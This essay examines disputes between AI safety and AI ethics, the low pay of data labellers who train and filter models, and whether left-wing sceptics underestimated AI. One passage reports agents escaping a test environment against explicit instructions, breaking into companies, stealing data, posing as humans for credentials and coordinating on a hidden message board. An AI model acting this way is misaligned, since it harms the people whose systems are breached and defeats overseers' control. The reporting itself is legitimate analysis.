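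Public money in Britain was far less evenly divided. In 2023 the government gave £100 million to a taskforce on advanced AI, which became the AI Safety Institute that November. In October 2023 the government also offered up to £400,000 through the Fairness Innovation Challenge, a competition for ways to reduce bias in AI. The comparison is crude, because testing the largest models needs expensive engineers and computers, and regulators also deal with discrimination out of their ordinary budgets. It also doesn't show that ministers took the £100 million from anyone, and neither scheme was about pay or working conditions. But critics could reasonably ask why the government put so much more money into one kind of risk than the other.

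The network study by Roytburg and Miller narrowed 102,329 conference papers down to 6,442 using a keyword search checked by a language model. Of these, 2,874 were purely about safety, 2,959 were purely about ethics and 609 mixed the two. Safety papers did not outnumber ethics papers at these conferences, though the choice of conferences affects the balance. The count leaves out company research that never reaches a conference, and the cost of producing a paper varies widely between fields.

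The study does show that safety and ethics researchers seldom write together. To measure how far this exceeded chance, Roytburg and Miller kept the network of co-authors as it was and shuffled the safety and ethics labels among the researchers. A chain of up to five co-authorships connected 16.9% of the possible pairs of a safety researcher and an ethics researcher with the real labels, and 21.5% with the shuffled ones.

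Roytburg and Miller have weaker evidence for their claim that the links between the fields depend on a few people. The best-connected 5% of authors carried 88% of the shortest routes between the fields, but they carried 86% when the labels were random. Roytburg and Miller also reported that the routes through the top 1% vanished once they removed the 100 best-connected authors, but this happened with random labels too. In any network of this shape, most routes pass through a few well-connected people, so the result is weak evidence of a feud between safety and ethics.

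Roytburg and Miller thought separate conferences, funders and departments kept AI safety and AI ethics apart. This separation does not show whether one field takes money from the other. If they are right, each field is less likely to be spending the other's money, but a large grant to AI safety also does little for people who study wages or discrimination. Separation may lead to duplicated or missing work more than to diverted funds.

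They made three proposals for joining the fields:

1. Researchers should build shared tests. One test might check whether a model resists attempts to get round its safety rules while also treating different groups of people fairly.
2. Conferences should hold joint sessions and workshops that require engineers and social scientists to write together, and should use mixed panels of reviewers.
3. Each field should borrow the other's methods. Safety researchers' techniques for examining the inside of a model could help people audit it for bias, and participatory design, in which the people a system affects help to design it, could help decide whose values an AI should follow.

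Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh argued that defining AI safety as the prevention of extinction drives away researchers who want safe systems for other reasons, misleads the public about the field, and turns people who doubt the extinction forecasts against safety measures in general. They wanted the field to accept all these motives, as aviation and medical safety do. Gilardi has also told the University of Zurich that the public debate should not be "either-or".

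Of Roytburg and Miller's proposals, participatory design would matter most to workers. If warehouse staff helped to set the goals of the program that schedules them, researchers would learn something about whose intentions a system follows, and the staff might get better shifts. But Roytburg and Miller did not say who would pay workers for their time or what would happen if the workers rejected the program. Their other proposals would bring computer scientists into contact with social scientists but would not give unions any say over employers. A wider definition of safety could also let a company claim credit for safety research that has nothing to do with how it treats its staff.

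### Lawmakers' time

Meetings are the clearest case of limited attention, because time spent on one subject can't be spent on another. Britain held the first international AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023, with a programme focused on the most advanced systems. More than 100 unions, campaign groups and experts, including the Trades Union Congress, objected to the guest list and agenda in a letter to the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, saying the summit had marginalised the workers and communities most affected by AI.

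Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, conceded that the Bletchley summit emphasised existential risk. They thought this was normal for an international meeting, just as a climate summit puts global warming ahead of local air pollution. The comparison doesn't address the unions' objection, because they wanted workers to have a say in rules for cross-border AI too.

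Swoboda and colleagues gave the most careful account of the distraction argument. In their version, the first premise is that talk of existential risk raises hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debate while arguing for self-regulation, helps companies steer discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to legislate for future systems. The second premise is that talk with these effects distracts from the harms of current AI. They accepted that executives are prominent and that some trade-offs exist, but judged the argument "largely unsupported".

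They noted that funding for generative AI had grown almost eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, and thought ChatGPT's success explained this better than talk of extinction. On executives, they argued that rich industries usually dominate policy debates, normally by playing down risks, as tobacco and energy companies did. On corporate messages, they pointed to Google, whose chief executive apologised for biased and inaccurate AI-made pictures in 2024 and withdrew the feature. They also doubted the second premise, since one law can address several dangers, and cited evidence that interest in AI ethics had held steady or grown.

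Risto Uuk, who co-wrote the paper, works for the Future of Life Institute, which organised the pause letter. His affiliation is a reason to check the paper's argument, and parts of it are weak. Critics need only show that talk of extinction gave powerful people a more convenient subject, not that it made executives powerful. The Google example concerns pictures that customers could see. Companies have much less reason to apologise for the pay of contractors whom customers never meet, so pressure on a brand protects workers less than users.

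Swoboda and colleagues did show that a company can have an interest in emphasising either extinction or present harms. They quoted Nick Clegg, then president of global affairs at Meta, who, like the critics, wanted full attention on the problems of existing AI and doubted futuristic forecasts. Meta would have had to obey any rules on more advanced models. If critics can suspect OpenAI of talking about extinction to avoid regulation, others can suspect Meta of talking about present harms for the same reason.

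Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, agreed that the tobacco industry sowed doubt about danger, but argued that AI companies had invented a different method. In this account, the companies exaggerated a future danger to make documented harms look small and to make themselves seem the only ones able to handle the technology. Kayser-Bril's main example was Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, who in September 2023 repeated the warning about extinction, then praised the voluntary rules that American companies had accepted, and later pushed to weaken the EU's AI Act.

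Those events happened, but the connection between them is weak. The Commission's main proposal to loosen the Act came in November 2025, more than two years after the speech, and officials defended it as a way to cut costs for business. Extinction talk did not stop the Act from passing in 2024. The Act bans most software that reads employees' emotions and treats programs for hiring, promoting and dismissing people as high-risk, although the EU has since delayed the high-risk rules. Kayser-Bril also offered no record of the companies planning the strategy, and thought it more likely that executives had each noticed that the story worked than that they had secretly agreed to use it.

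On 13 September 2023, at the height of the debate, US lawmakers including Pramila Jayapal and Edward Markey wrote to nine companies, among them OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, about underpaid and overworked data workers. They asked for answers by 11 October. The Office of Rep. Pramila Jayapal's *Rep. Jayapal, Sen. Markey Lead Colleagues in Demanding Answers from AI Companies* (2023) quotes them telling companies not to build AI "on the backs of exploited workers". Turkopticon (2023), an organisation of people who do paid tasks on Amazon's platform, welcomed the letter. Technology chief executives attended a closed meeting in the Senate the same day, as did the heads of the AFL-CIO and the Writers Guild of America West. A letter is much weaker than a law, but Congress passed no general law on extinction from AI either.

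President Biden's order on AI, issued two days before Bletchley, also covered both subjects. It set rules on safety tests and required the Department of Labor to write principles for employers who use AI. President Trump cancelled both when he revoked the order in January 2025.

Britain's AI Safety Institute is the best-documented case of a public body dropping work on a present harm. On 14 February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed it the AI Security Institute. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* said that the institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". It would instead focus on dangers such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, with a new team on criminal misuse. An associate director at the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies technology and society, told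 The Independent that he was deeply concerned (*Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*).

Kyle (2025) defended the decision in a letter to the chair of the Commons science committee. He wrote that other programmes in his department already dealt with bias, and named the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which had started with £400,000. He also wrote that the government could not ignore risks from the models themselves, so the central concern of AI safety remained after the change of name, while bias was dropped. Neither document mentions workers' pay or conditions.

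But Kyle talked about national security and economic growth, and extinction was not his main reason. On the same day, he announced an agreement with Anthropic on using AI in public services. Fortune (2025) noted that he closely echoed the message of that week's Paris summit, where the American vice-president, J. D. Vance, had warned against too much caution. The AI Now Institute saw a turn towards defence. The word "safety" had become unwelcome by then, which is hard to explain if the policy was based on fear of extinction.

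Some lawmakers had already accepted the distraction argument. According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, a House of Lords committee called apocalyptic concerns exaggerated and said they must not divert policymakers from immediate problems, though it would not rule out catastrophe.

Of the three claims, only the one about lawmakers has much support, and it holds more for particular agendas than for legislation as a whole. The Bletchley summit could cover few subjects and gave most of its agenda to advanced systems, and Britain's best-funded AI body left bias to a much smaller scheme. But no one has identified a worker-protection bill that failed because politicians were busy with extinction. The closest case is in California, where Governor Gavin Newsom signed a law on catastrophic risks from the largest models in September 2025 and two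 weeks later vetoed a union-backed bill that would have stopped employers relying solely on software to discipline or dismiss workers. The legislature had passed both bills, though, and Newsom objected that the second would burden businesses using even harmless tools. He had vetoed a stronger bill on catastrophic risk the year before, partly because of the burden on AI companies.

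## Who does the paid work of making AI models safe?

AI safety depends on the work of the data workers whom Jayapal, Markey and their colleagues asked about in September 2023. If the AI risk communities have neglected workers, this should be easiest to see in their case.

### From a ranking to a refusal

A company first trains a language model to predict the next word in a vast quantity of text. The resulting model will continue a threat as fluently as a recipe. To turn it into an assistant, developers have relied on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a method that Paul Christiano and colleagues applied to Atari games and simulated robots in 2017. OpenAI explained how it used RLHF on InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT, in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022):

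1. Labellers wrote good answers to customers' requests and to some requests they had made up. OpenAI trained the model to imitate these answers, using about 13,000 prompts.
2. Labellers ranked the model's own answers to about 33,000 prompts, looking at four to nine answers at a time. A second program, the reward model, learned to give each answer a score that predicted the rankings.
3. The language model practised on about 31,000 prompts without any labellers. The reward model scored its answers, and training shifted the language model towards whatever scored well, with a penalty for straying too far from what it had learned in the first step.

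Suppose a user asks how to poison a neighbour's dog, and one answer gives a recipe while another refuses. If the reward model scores the refusal at 1 and the recipe at −1, it predicts that a labeller will prefer the refusal with a probability of 1/(1 + e<sup>−2</sup>), or about 88%. Training then widens the gap between the scores a little if the labeller does prefer the refusal, or narrows it a lot if the labeller prefers the recipe. Ranking four answers produces six such pairs and ranking nine produces 36, so OpenAI had between 200,000 and 1.2 million comparisons to train on. The reward model then used the labellers' preferences to score answers they had never seen.

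InstructGPT's labellers might have chosen the recipe, because during training OpenAI told them to put helpfulness to the user above avoiding harm. The finished model usually did what people asked, even when it was harmful. Labellers judge the answers by criteria the company sets. According to Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), the company wanted refusals from the start and gave some workers "red-team" tasks, which meant trying to provoke the model into harmful answers.

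About 40 contractors supplied InstructGPT's human data. The first and third steps of its training together used less than 2% of the computing OpenAI had used to train the underlying model, GPT-3. According to OpenAI, the method made models more helpful than a hundredfold increase in size did.

### Nairobi

Data workers also label thousands of examples of hate speech, violence and sexual abuse, which companies use to train filters. These filters detect similar material in a chatbot's answers or in the text that will train the next model.

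In January 2023 the journalist Billy Perrigo reported in Time on the people who had labelled OpenAI's examples, and the mailing list Nexa reposted the main passages. From November 2021, OpenAI sent tens of thousands of snippets of text to Sama, a San Francisco outsourcing firm that employed labellers in Nairobi and called itself an "ethical AI" company. Some snippets described child sexual abuse, torture or suicide in graphic detail. Perrigo examined payslips and internal documents, interviewed four Sama employees, and found that the labellers took home between about $1.32 and $2 an hour. One labeller said he had recurring visions of a scene he had read.

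The trade publication BigDATAwire, summarising more of Time's findings, reported that most of the labellers earned $170 a month plus bonuses of up to $70, and worked nine-hour shifts. Three workers said they had to read 150 to 250 passages a day, or one every two to four minutes. Sama said the number was 70, or about one every eight minutes. In The Guardian's *‘It’s destroyed me completely’*, a Sama spokesperson put the pay at $1.46 to $3.74 an hour. The two accounts nearly agree on the lowest pay and differ mainly on the highest.

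A spokesperson said the workers could see licensed therapists at any time (Allwork.Space, 2023), but former labellers told the Guardian that they got too little psychological support or none. OpenAI defended the work as necessary to keep violent and sexual material out of its training data and products.

Sama ended the contract in February 2022, eight months early, because of the distress the work caused. The company had also begun a pilot project for OpenAI in which staff were to view and label violent and sexual images, some of them illegal under American law. Richard Mathenge, one of the labellers, said the end of the contract left them without an income while they were dealing with serious trauma.

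The worst-paid labellers, whose work included reading about child abuse, took home slightly less than a receptionist's minimum wage in Nairobi, which Time put at $1.52 an hour. Kenya had no single minimum wage. Defenders of the arrangement point out that wages in Kenya are low, but this pay was low even by local standards. Raising it would also have cost little. Windows Central's *The human cost behind ChatGPT is worse than you think* reported from Time's figures that the contracts were worth $200,000 and paid Sama $12.50 an hour, six to nine times what the labellers took home. Sama had to cover taxes, offices and supervisors out of the difference. At that rate, the contracts covered 16,000 hours of work, so even if every labeller had taken home $2 an hour, doubling their pay would have cost $32,000 before tax.

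Later investigations found similar complaints elsewhere. In *Gruelling, low-paid human work behind generative AI curtain*, written for the news agency AFP, Rojas interviewed a Venezuelan in Colombia who earned 5 to 25 US cents a task on five platforms. She said that one of them owed her about $900, but a non-disclosure agreement stopped her from naming it. Rojas also reported that Remotasks, a subsidiary of the data company Scale AI, paid about one cent for tasks that could take hours. Scale AI replied that it paid at least the minimum wage wherever it operated, which cannot be true of those tasks. OpenAI said it had strict rules for its subcontractors on fair pay and safety. Anthropic said it required its subcontractors to pay data labellers at least $16 an hour.

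Critics also complained about conditions in rich countries. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report by the American union AWU-CWA and the campaign group TechEquity, described low wages, unpaid training time and a lack of mental health protection for data workers in the United States. It also found that the workers valued how flexible and accessible the work was.

### Did alignment researchers overlook their labellers?

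In 2022, shortly before ChatGPT appeared, *The Exploited Labor Behind Artificial Intelligence* by Williams, Miceli and Gebru applied Gray and Suri's argument about hidden "ghost work" to AI research. One of its examples was ImageNet, the collection of labelled pictures that set off the boom in deep learning. The dataset's creators could afford it only because Amazon's Mechanical Turk let them split the work among thousands of people for as little as a few cents a task. Williams and colleagues made the distraction argument on behalf of such workers, but they mainly criticised their own field, AI ethics, whose researchers had concentrated on removing bias from data and had built careers on cheap crowd work.

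The charge seems to fit AI alignment especially well, because the field wants machines to follow human values and gets many of its examples of those values from contractors. But alignment papers disclose more about these people than the charge suggests. In both *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) and the InstructGPT paper, OpenAI's researchers thanked their contractors by name. The InstructGPT paper's section "Who are we aligning to?" acknowledges that the answer is a small, mostly English-speaking group in the United States and Southeast Asia, whose preferences were partly shaped by the fact that labelling was "a paid job". Of the 19 labellers who answered a survey, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American. Seventeen said their pay was fair, and none disagreed.

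However, the paper does not state the pay, and fewer than half the team answered their client's survey. The workers in Nairobi were a different group, who worked on the separate filter and whose conditions became public through a journalist. Anthropic disclosed a little more. It said that it tried to pay all its workers, most of whom it recruited in the United States, significantly above California's minimum wage, and that it gave bonuses to pieceworkers who hit technical problems. In 2025 it required its subcontractors to pay at least $16 an hour, slightly below California's minimum of $16.50. The two pay policies are not directly comparable, because the first was an aim for one project and the second is a minimum for many. The $16 is still about eight times the highest pay that Time found in Nairobi.

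The companies also gave labellers little say. OpenAI preferred labellers who agreed with its researchers on at least about three-quarters of test cases. Anthropic did not select for agreement, and *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) interprets Anthropic's approach as treating workers' answers as evidence about which response is better. Staff at both companies wrote the rules. Alignment researchers had therefore thought hard about labellers as a source of values, but much less about their wages, contracts and health as employees.

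Working conditions may also affect the quality of the training data. Anthropic noticed that piece rates encouraged quicker conversations. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, found that removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. They did not test whether hurry or low pay caused the inconsistency, and outsiders can learn little about this while companies keep their data private. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, still lists as open questions who the raters are and whether repetitive rating changes their preferences.

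Williams and colleagues argued that companies unable to exploit labour could not spread harmful technology as quickly, but this claim has not held up. The Sama contract was too small for fair pay to have slowed OpenAI, and AI companies have since paid specialists far more without slowing down. This strengthens the moral complaint, because the companies could easily have afforded to treat people better.

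### Unions, lawsuits and a client that can leave

Kenyan workers began to organise before the OpenAI story appeared. Perrigo's earlier investigation into moderators who removed violent posts from Facebook led to a lawsuit and a successful vote to form a union, according to the *Columbia Journalism Review*. In the documentary *Data Workers Organizing*, Mathenge traced the founding of the African Content Moderators Union in 2023 to conditions at Sama. *In Nairobi's Silicon Savanna, African workers are taking on Big Tech* (Hellerstein, 2023) described moderators who had worked for Meta, TikTok and OpenAI campaigning together that year. Former OpenAI labellers also petitioned Kenya's parliament in 2023. Workers also formed the Data Labelers Association, which had about 800 members when AFP interviewed its vice-president. It has asked the platforms to accept a code of conduct with proper contracts,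 breaks and psychological care.

The clearest gains so far have come in court. In September 2024 Kenya's Court of Appeal ruled that moderators could sue Meta there, even though Meta had employed them only through contractors. Omelo and Nyarianya reported in *COTU hails landmark court ruling protecting outsourced workers* that a later ruling gave outsourced workers the right to join unions and benefit from collective agreements. Muthoni reported in *30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims* that another 30 former moderators have sued Meta and Sama for 3.6 billion shillings, roughly $28 million. But in November 2026 the Oversight Lab, a human rights organisation, was still calling for compensation and tighter rules for outsourcing firms, Ngugi (2026) reported in *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators*.

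Outsourcing weakens a union because the company paying for the work can leave. In April 2026 Meta ended a large contract with Sama, and Sama announced that it would lay off 1,108 people in Nairobi. Capital FM's *Sama to lay off 1,108 Nairobi staff after Meta contract exit* (2026) gives no reason for Meta's decision. American workers faced the same problem in September 2025, when GlobalLogic, a contractor that helped to train Google's Gemini, fired almost 250 people after several had complained about pay and conditions. One of the fired workers had joined the Alphabet Workers Union, which Williams and colleagues had praised for uniting well-paid engineers with contractors. Google said that GlobalLogic was responsible for its own employees.

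Unions have responded by pursuing the larger companies across borders. Martial (2026) reported in *Workers’ internationalism in action* that the telecommunications branch of the CGT, a French union federation, has joined Kenyan organisations in serving a formal notice on Téléperformance, a French outsourcing company with more than 400,000 staff. Workers at TikTok and two outsourcing firms in Germany have formed works councils, elected bodies that employers there must consult.

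In late November 2026, more than 100 people met online to launch Data Workers United, a network that Gebru's institute, DAIR, and the Berlin group Superrr set up with data workers from several countries. The German article *Datenarbeiter:innen hinter KI vereinen ihre Kräfte* (Dachwitz, 2026) describes plans to train members, support industrial disputes and hold a world congress in 2027. Its funding comes from a philanthropic organisation in the network of the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar and his wife Pam. Critics who distrust AI safety because it is funded by technology fortunes should question this funding too.

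### Experts and machines as raters

Since about 2025, AI companies have increasingly wanted ratings from professionals. A model can learn programming by trial and error because a computer can check whether code runs, but no program can check whether a legal argument or an advertisement is good. Companies therefore pay lawyers, doctors and writers to write detailed criteria for a good answer, and train models against those criteria. In October 2026 recruiters advertised up to $400 an hour for lawyers, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026). In *AI companies are paying white-collar experts to train LLMs*, Malone (2026) treated rates of $100 or more as a trend and asked whether the work threatens the experts' own jobs.

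| Work | Reported pay |
|---|---|
| Labelling abusive text for OpenAI, Nairobi, 2021–22 | $1.32–$2 an hour after tax (Time); $1.46–$3.74 an hour (Sama) |
| Tasks on several platforms, Colombia | 5–25 cents a task |
| Anthropic's minimum for subcontractors | $16 an hour |
| Biology, coding or language expertise for a Scale AI subsidiary | $30–$50 an hour |
| Copywriting for the data company Mercor | From $45 an hour |
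| Legal expertise | Up to $400 an hour |

Good hourly pay does not guarantee a steady income if the work can stop without warning. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese article whose title means "Their new job is teaching AI to replace them", follows a writer under the pseudonym Katya. AI had taken over much of her content marketing work. An AI interviewed her for Mercor, which said that about 30,000 professionals worked on its platform each week. She agreed to install monitoring software on her computer and joined several hundred people writing model questions, ideal answers and marking criteria for a client whose name they did not know. She enjoyed the work and thought the pay was good. The project stopped two days after she started, and a few days later a manager cancelled it, which ended her plan to save for a flat. Her next offer came on a Sunday evening, 45 minutes before the induction.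 Like most of the workers in the article, she feared retaliation if she gave her real name.

Better pay therefore resolves one part of the criticism for people with the right qualifications, but it does not remove the insecurity, secrecy and surveillance that low-paid labellers had complained about. The better-paid work also adds a new problem, because Katya was teaching models to do the job she had lost, whereas Sama's labellers were not training their replacements in any obvious sense. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) found laid-off office staff, underemployed writers and recent graduates in the same market. It is sensible for each of them to take the work, since the companies will find somebody else if they refuse, and only an organised profession could bargain over the terms.

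The other large change is that AI systems now do much of the rating. Anthropic published an early version of the method, Constitutional AI, in December 2022. The model drafts an answer to a harmful request, criticises the draft against a written list of principles and rewrites it. Developers then train the model on the rewritten answers. Next, an AI system compares pairs of answers using the same principles, and the company uses its choices instead of labellers' rankings to train the reward model to recognise harmless answers. In the original work, people still rated helpfulness.

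Anthropic counted among the advantages of AI raters that fewer people would have to read disturbing material, which is better for such workers than therapy afterwards. But this does nothing for people who are already ill, and some will lose an income they need. Using AI raters also gives more control to whoever writes the principles. Human labellers never had much influence, but each could rank an answer in a way the company had not expected. A company that relies on AI raters has less need to hire people who might do that.

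The older jobs have not disappeared. In March, Koebler (2026) reported in *'AI Is African Intelligence'* that underpaid Kenyans were still training and moderating AI systems and working behind sex chatbots. In Chile, a data worker named Susana Opazo has been filming herself doing housework so that companies can train robots to do it.

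## Have the critics underestimated AI?

The lawyers and copywriters whom AI companies pay to train models are helping to build their own competitors. Some of AI's best-known critics on the left have said for years that these models cannot do what their makers promise. The AI risk communities have been criticised for ignoring wages, and the critics' forecasts deserve the same scrutiny.

### What the sceptics said

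In February 2009, in the comments on his blog, Dale Carrico wrote that he worried little about machine overlords because "the Robot God is total bunkum, so who cares?" He was answering a reader who feared that James Hughes wanted to police machines that might never exist. Carrico was happy for governments to regulate software that spread its burdens and benefits unfairly, so his wider case against futurism did not need the remark. Nobody has built a superintelligence, so nobody has proved him wrong about it. But dismissing the question left him no way of noticing if superintelligence became more likely.

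A more influential argument came from linguistics. In 2020 Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued that training on text alone "cannot in principle lead to learning of meaning". They imagined a clever octopus that taps the undersea cable between two castaways on separate islands and studies their messages until it can impersonate one of them. Then a bear attacks the other castaway, who asks how to fight it off with some sticks. The octopus can't help, because it has never connected the words to bears or sticks. A year later Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell called a language model a "stochastic parrot", meaning it strings words together by probability without any idea of what they refer to. Much of their paper was about other problems, such as the energy large models use and the prejudices in their training data.

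The octopus argument has failed as a prediction, though if it is a definition of meaning, nothing a model does can refute it. Bender and Koller gave GPT-2, a leading model of the time, the castaway's plea for help with a bear and got useless replies, whereas any of today's chatbots gives sensible advice. A defender could answer that models now also learn from pictures, human ratings and problems with checkable answers. That defence works, but it limits the argument to systems trained without these additions, which few people still use.

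In Transformer's *The left is missing out on AI*, the journalist Dan Kagan-Kans found versions of the parrot idea in the left-wing magazines The Nation, The New Republic, The New York Review of Books and N+1. He wrote that Bender knew she was taking a side in a long dispute about the philosophy of language, but that many people who repeated her phrase thought they were describing what the software could do.

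By 2025 critics were making broader claims. In their book *The AI Con*, Bender and Alex Hanna called AI "a bill of goods you are being sold to line someone's pockets". That autumn N+1 forecast that AI's progress, "already slowing with the release of GPT-5, will stall". In January, Bender (2026) argued in *Artificial Intelligence* that the term does not refer to any coherent technology that exists or soon will.

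The critics' bluntest reactions came in September 2026, after the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused AI companies of gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, who stayed at the company, put the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a decade at more than 10%. The British socialist Richard Seymour replied on X that the risk was "100 percent bullshit" and that the industry had used such claims as a "PR game" for years. Nathan Robinson, who publishes the American magazine Current Affairs, asked what the mechanism would be, and whether a robot would set up "a secret lab where it makes a deadly virus". In the Jacobin article *AI Hype Is Real. So Is AI Risk*, Phillips (2026) quoted Seymour and Robinson and disagreed with them.

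### What AI had done by late 2026

Mathematics is a hard test for the parrot account, because a proof has to be correct as well as fluent. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released an AI-written proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a claim from 2002 about the limits of computation, with a version for Lean, a program that checks every step. Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, thought the proof used a completely new construction, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported in *The Mathocalypse* (2026). In November AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open since 1859. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026), an analysis on LessWrong, counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved in six months during this wave of AI results, compared with a previous record of four in a whole year.

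N+1's forecast of a stall was therefore badly wrong. Bender could still say that these systems understand nothing, but nobody can now infer from this what the systems can do.

AI agents had also broken the limits companies set for them. OpenAI gave a group of agents a difficult task in a test environment it believed was cut off from the internet. According to Common Dreams, a progressive American news site, the agents found unknown security flaws, escaped, broke into several companies and stole data from one of them, Hugging Face. They pretended to be human to obtain credentials, left one another more than 100,000 messages on a hidden board, and in some cases managed other agents. Phillips noted that the agents had explicit instructions not to go online. Anthropic, Meta and Mistral later admitted that their own models had escaped from test environments.

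Seymour made a longer and more careful argument a few days after his post, in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026). He accepted that Coxon and Hubinger believed what they said, but he objected to the word "goal". A language model, he wrote, is a fixed function that does not persist over time and has no more goals of its own than a thermostat does. Researchers may describe a model as if it had goals, because the description predicts its behaviour well. But he thought people who feared extinction mistook this description for a real cause that could lead a machine to hide its intentions and seize resources.

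He may be right about what goes on inside a model, but people still need to predict what it will do, just as they would with a faulty thermostat that overheats their house. His point about persistence also fits a bare model better than an agent, which is a model that other software runs in a loop with tools and a record of earlier steps. OpenAI's agents kept part of that record on their message board. The agents seem to have been pursuing the task OpenAI gave them, so the incident does not show that they had secret aims. Common Dreams drew the same distinction and considered it dangerous enough that agents pursued assigned goals by unforeseen methods.

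Brian Merchant, a journalist who writes the newsletter Blood in the Machine, also doubted that AI would turn on people. In *The politics and possibilities of ‘AI could kill us all’* (2026), he acknowledged that companies had allowed their systems to commit criminal hacks, but wrote that the systems had acted as they did because "people have programmed, calibrated, and directed them to". He was right to blame people, because OpenAI should answer for the break-ins. But his explanation is misleading about agents that went online against instructions.

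One answer to Robinson's question is that scientists have already used generative AI to design complete viral genomes, and 16 of the designs became working viruses. These infect only bacteria and might help to treat infections. Making a virus that kills everyone would be vastly harder, and Hubinger's 10% is a personal judgement. But *If You Think Your Product Could Wipe Out Humanity, It Shouldn’t Exist*, published in Robinson's own magazine, Current Affairs, argues that AI risks many kinds of catastrophic harm whether or not it causes extinction.

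The sceptics have better evidence on reliability. In Jacobin's *AI Destruction Isn’t Hypothetical. It’s Already Here* (2026), Branko Marcetic described a CNN report about an American military analyst who used a chatbot in the spring of 2026 to write up the cargo of a Chinese ship in the Middle East. The chatbot falsely listed parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The military prepared to board the ship, and planes had taken off before officials realised the analyst's report was wrong. Marcetic concluded that AI is dangerous now because it makes mistakes and people trust it.

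That conclusion is compatible with the results in mathematics. The proof checker Lean rejects any proof with a false step, but nobody checked the cargo until aircraft were in the air. AI is much more useful when people can easily check its answers, and an account of its abilities in 2026 has to include both cases.

### Three claims inside "criti-hype"

Sceptics often call warnings about superintelligence "criti-hype". Lee Vinsel, a scholar of technology at Virginia Tech, coined the word in 2021 for "criticism that both feeds and feeds on hype". He was mainly complaining about academics and journalists who believed companies' boasts and presented them as dangers. If a company claimed that its software could steer people's behaviour, for example, these critics warned of mind control. By 2026 writers were also using the word for warnings from inside AI companies, which Merchant calls "doom marketing".

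People who use the word this way are usually making three claims at once:

- AI can do little.
- Companies exaggerate what AI can do.
- Warnings of catastrophe help the companies.

The critics' claims about exaggeration and self-interest can be true even if AI is very powerful. In the late 1950s American politicians and air force officers warned that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles. The "missile gap" did not exist, and the warnings were good for arms manufacturers, but Soviet missiles could still destroy cities.

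AI companies do exaggerate. In October 2025 an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The mathematician who maintains the list pointed out that the model had only found published solutions he had missed. Anyone who concluded from this that AI would never solve famous problems was wrong within a year. Jacobin's *Don’t Believe the Hype — or Doom — About AI* (2025) treats hype as a structural part of an industry that runs on venture capital, which is plausible because investors are paying for future results that nobody can inspect. Danny Katch is just as hostile to the industry's hype, but accepts in *Capitalist Unrealism* that language models have achieved breakthroughs in automating writing and coding.

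The evidence that warnings help the companies is mixed. Investors may take a warning as a boast about the technology, and talk of extinction did not stop them from buying Anthropic's shares. But Bernie Sanders responded to the agents' escape with plans for a bill to ban superintelligence, which no company trying to build it would want. Phillips added that many people who give warnings have nothing to sell. One of them is Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, who has warned about risks to the banks' computer systems.

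On 12 September, Merchant himself suggested that the fear of extinction might help the movement against the AI companies. Twelve days later, he wrote in *The AI extinction narrative is winning out* (Merchant, 2026) that the same story was leaving Anthropic and OpenAI "poised for maximal profit". He could be right both times, because warnings of extinction are free advertising for the companies if governments do nothing, but would lose them money if governments passed a ban.

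The word "criti-hype" also invites circular reasoning. A warning is criti-hype only if it overstates the technology, so a sceptic has to show that independently before using the label. Phillips made this point with the story of the boy who cried wolf, in which a real wolf follows the false alarms. Phillips also listed earlier fears that came to nothing, including the millennium bug, though that example is odd because programmers had spent years preventing it. The fable doesn't show that the current warnings are right, only that people still have to check them.

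*Deflating “Hype” Won’t Save Us* criticises the word "hype" from further left. It argues that calling something hype makes a technical claim about whether it works, but AI is also a series of political projects. Removing all the exaggeration would solve hardly any of the problems. Uber, for example, controls its drivers with software that works well.

### Can AI that does a bad job take a job?

Kagan-Kans thought the sceptics contradicted themselves about work, and called their picture of it "practically Cubist". They say that bosses are determined to replace people with AI, and also that AI can't do the work.

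The novelist and digital rights activist Cory Doctorow holds both views. He has called AI a "spicy autocomplete machine" and warned that "bosses are mass-firing productive workers and replacing them with janky AI". A worker who uses a machine as an assistant is sometimes called a centaur, and Doctorow calls a worker who has become the machine's assistant a "reverse centaur". Jacobin's *Cory Doctorow on the Right — and Wrong — Way to Criticize AI* (2026) gives his explanation that salesmen can persuade a boss that a system does a job when it doesn't. Bender and Hanna do not expect AI to replace most people's jobs but think "it will make your job a lot shittier".

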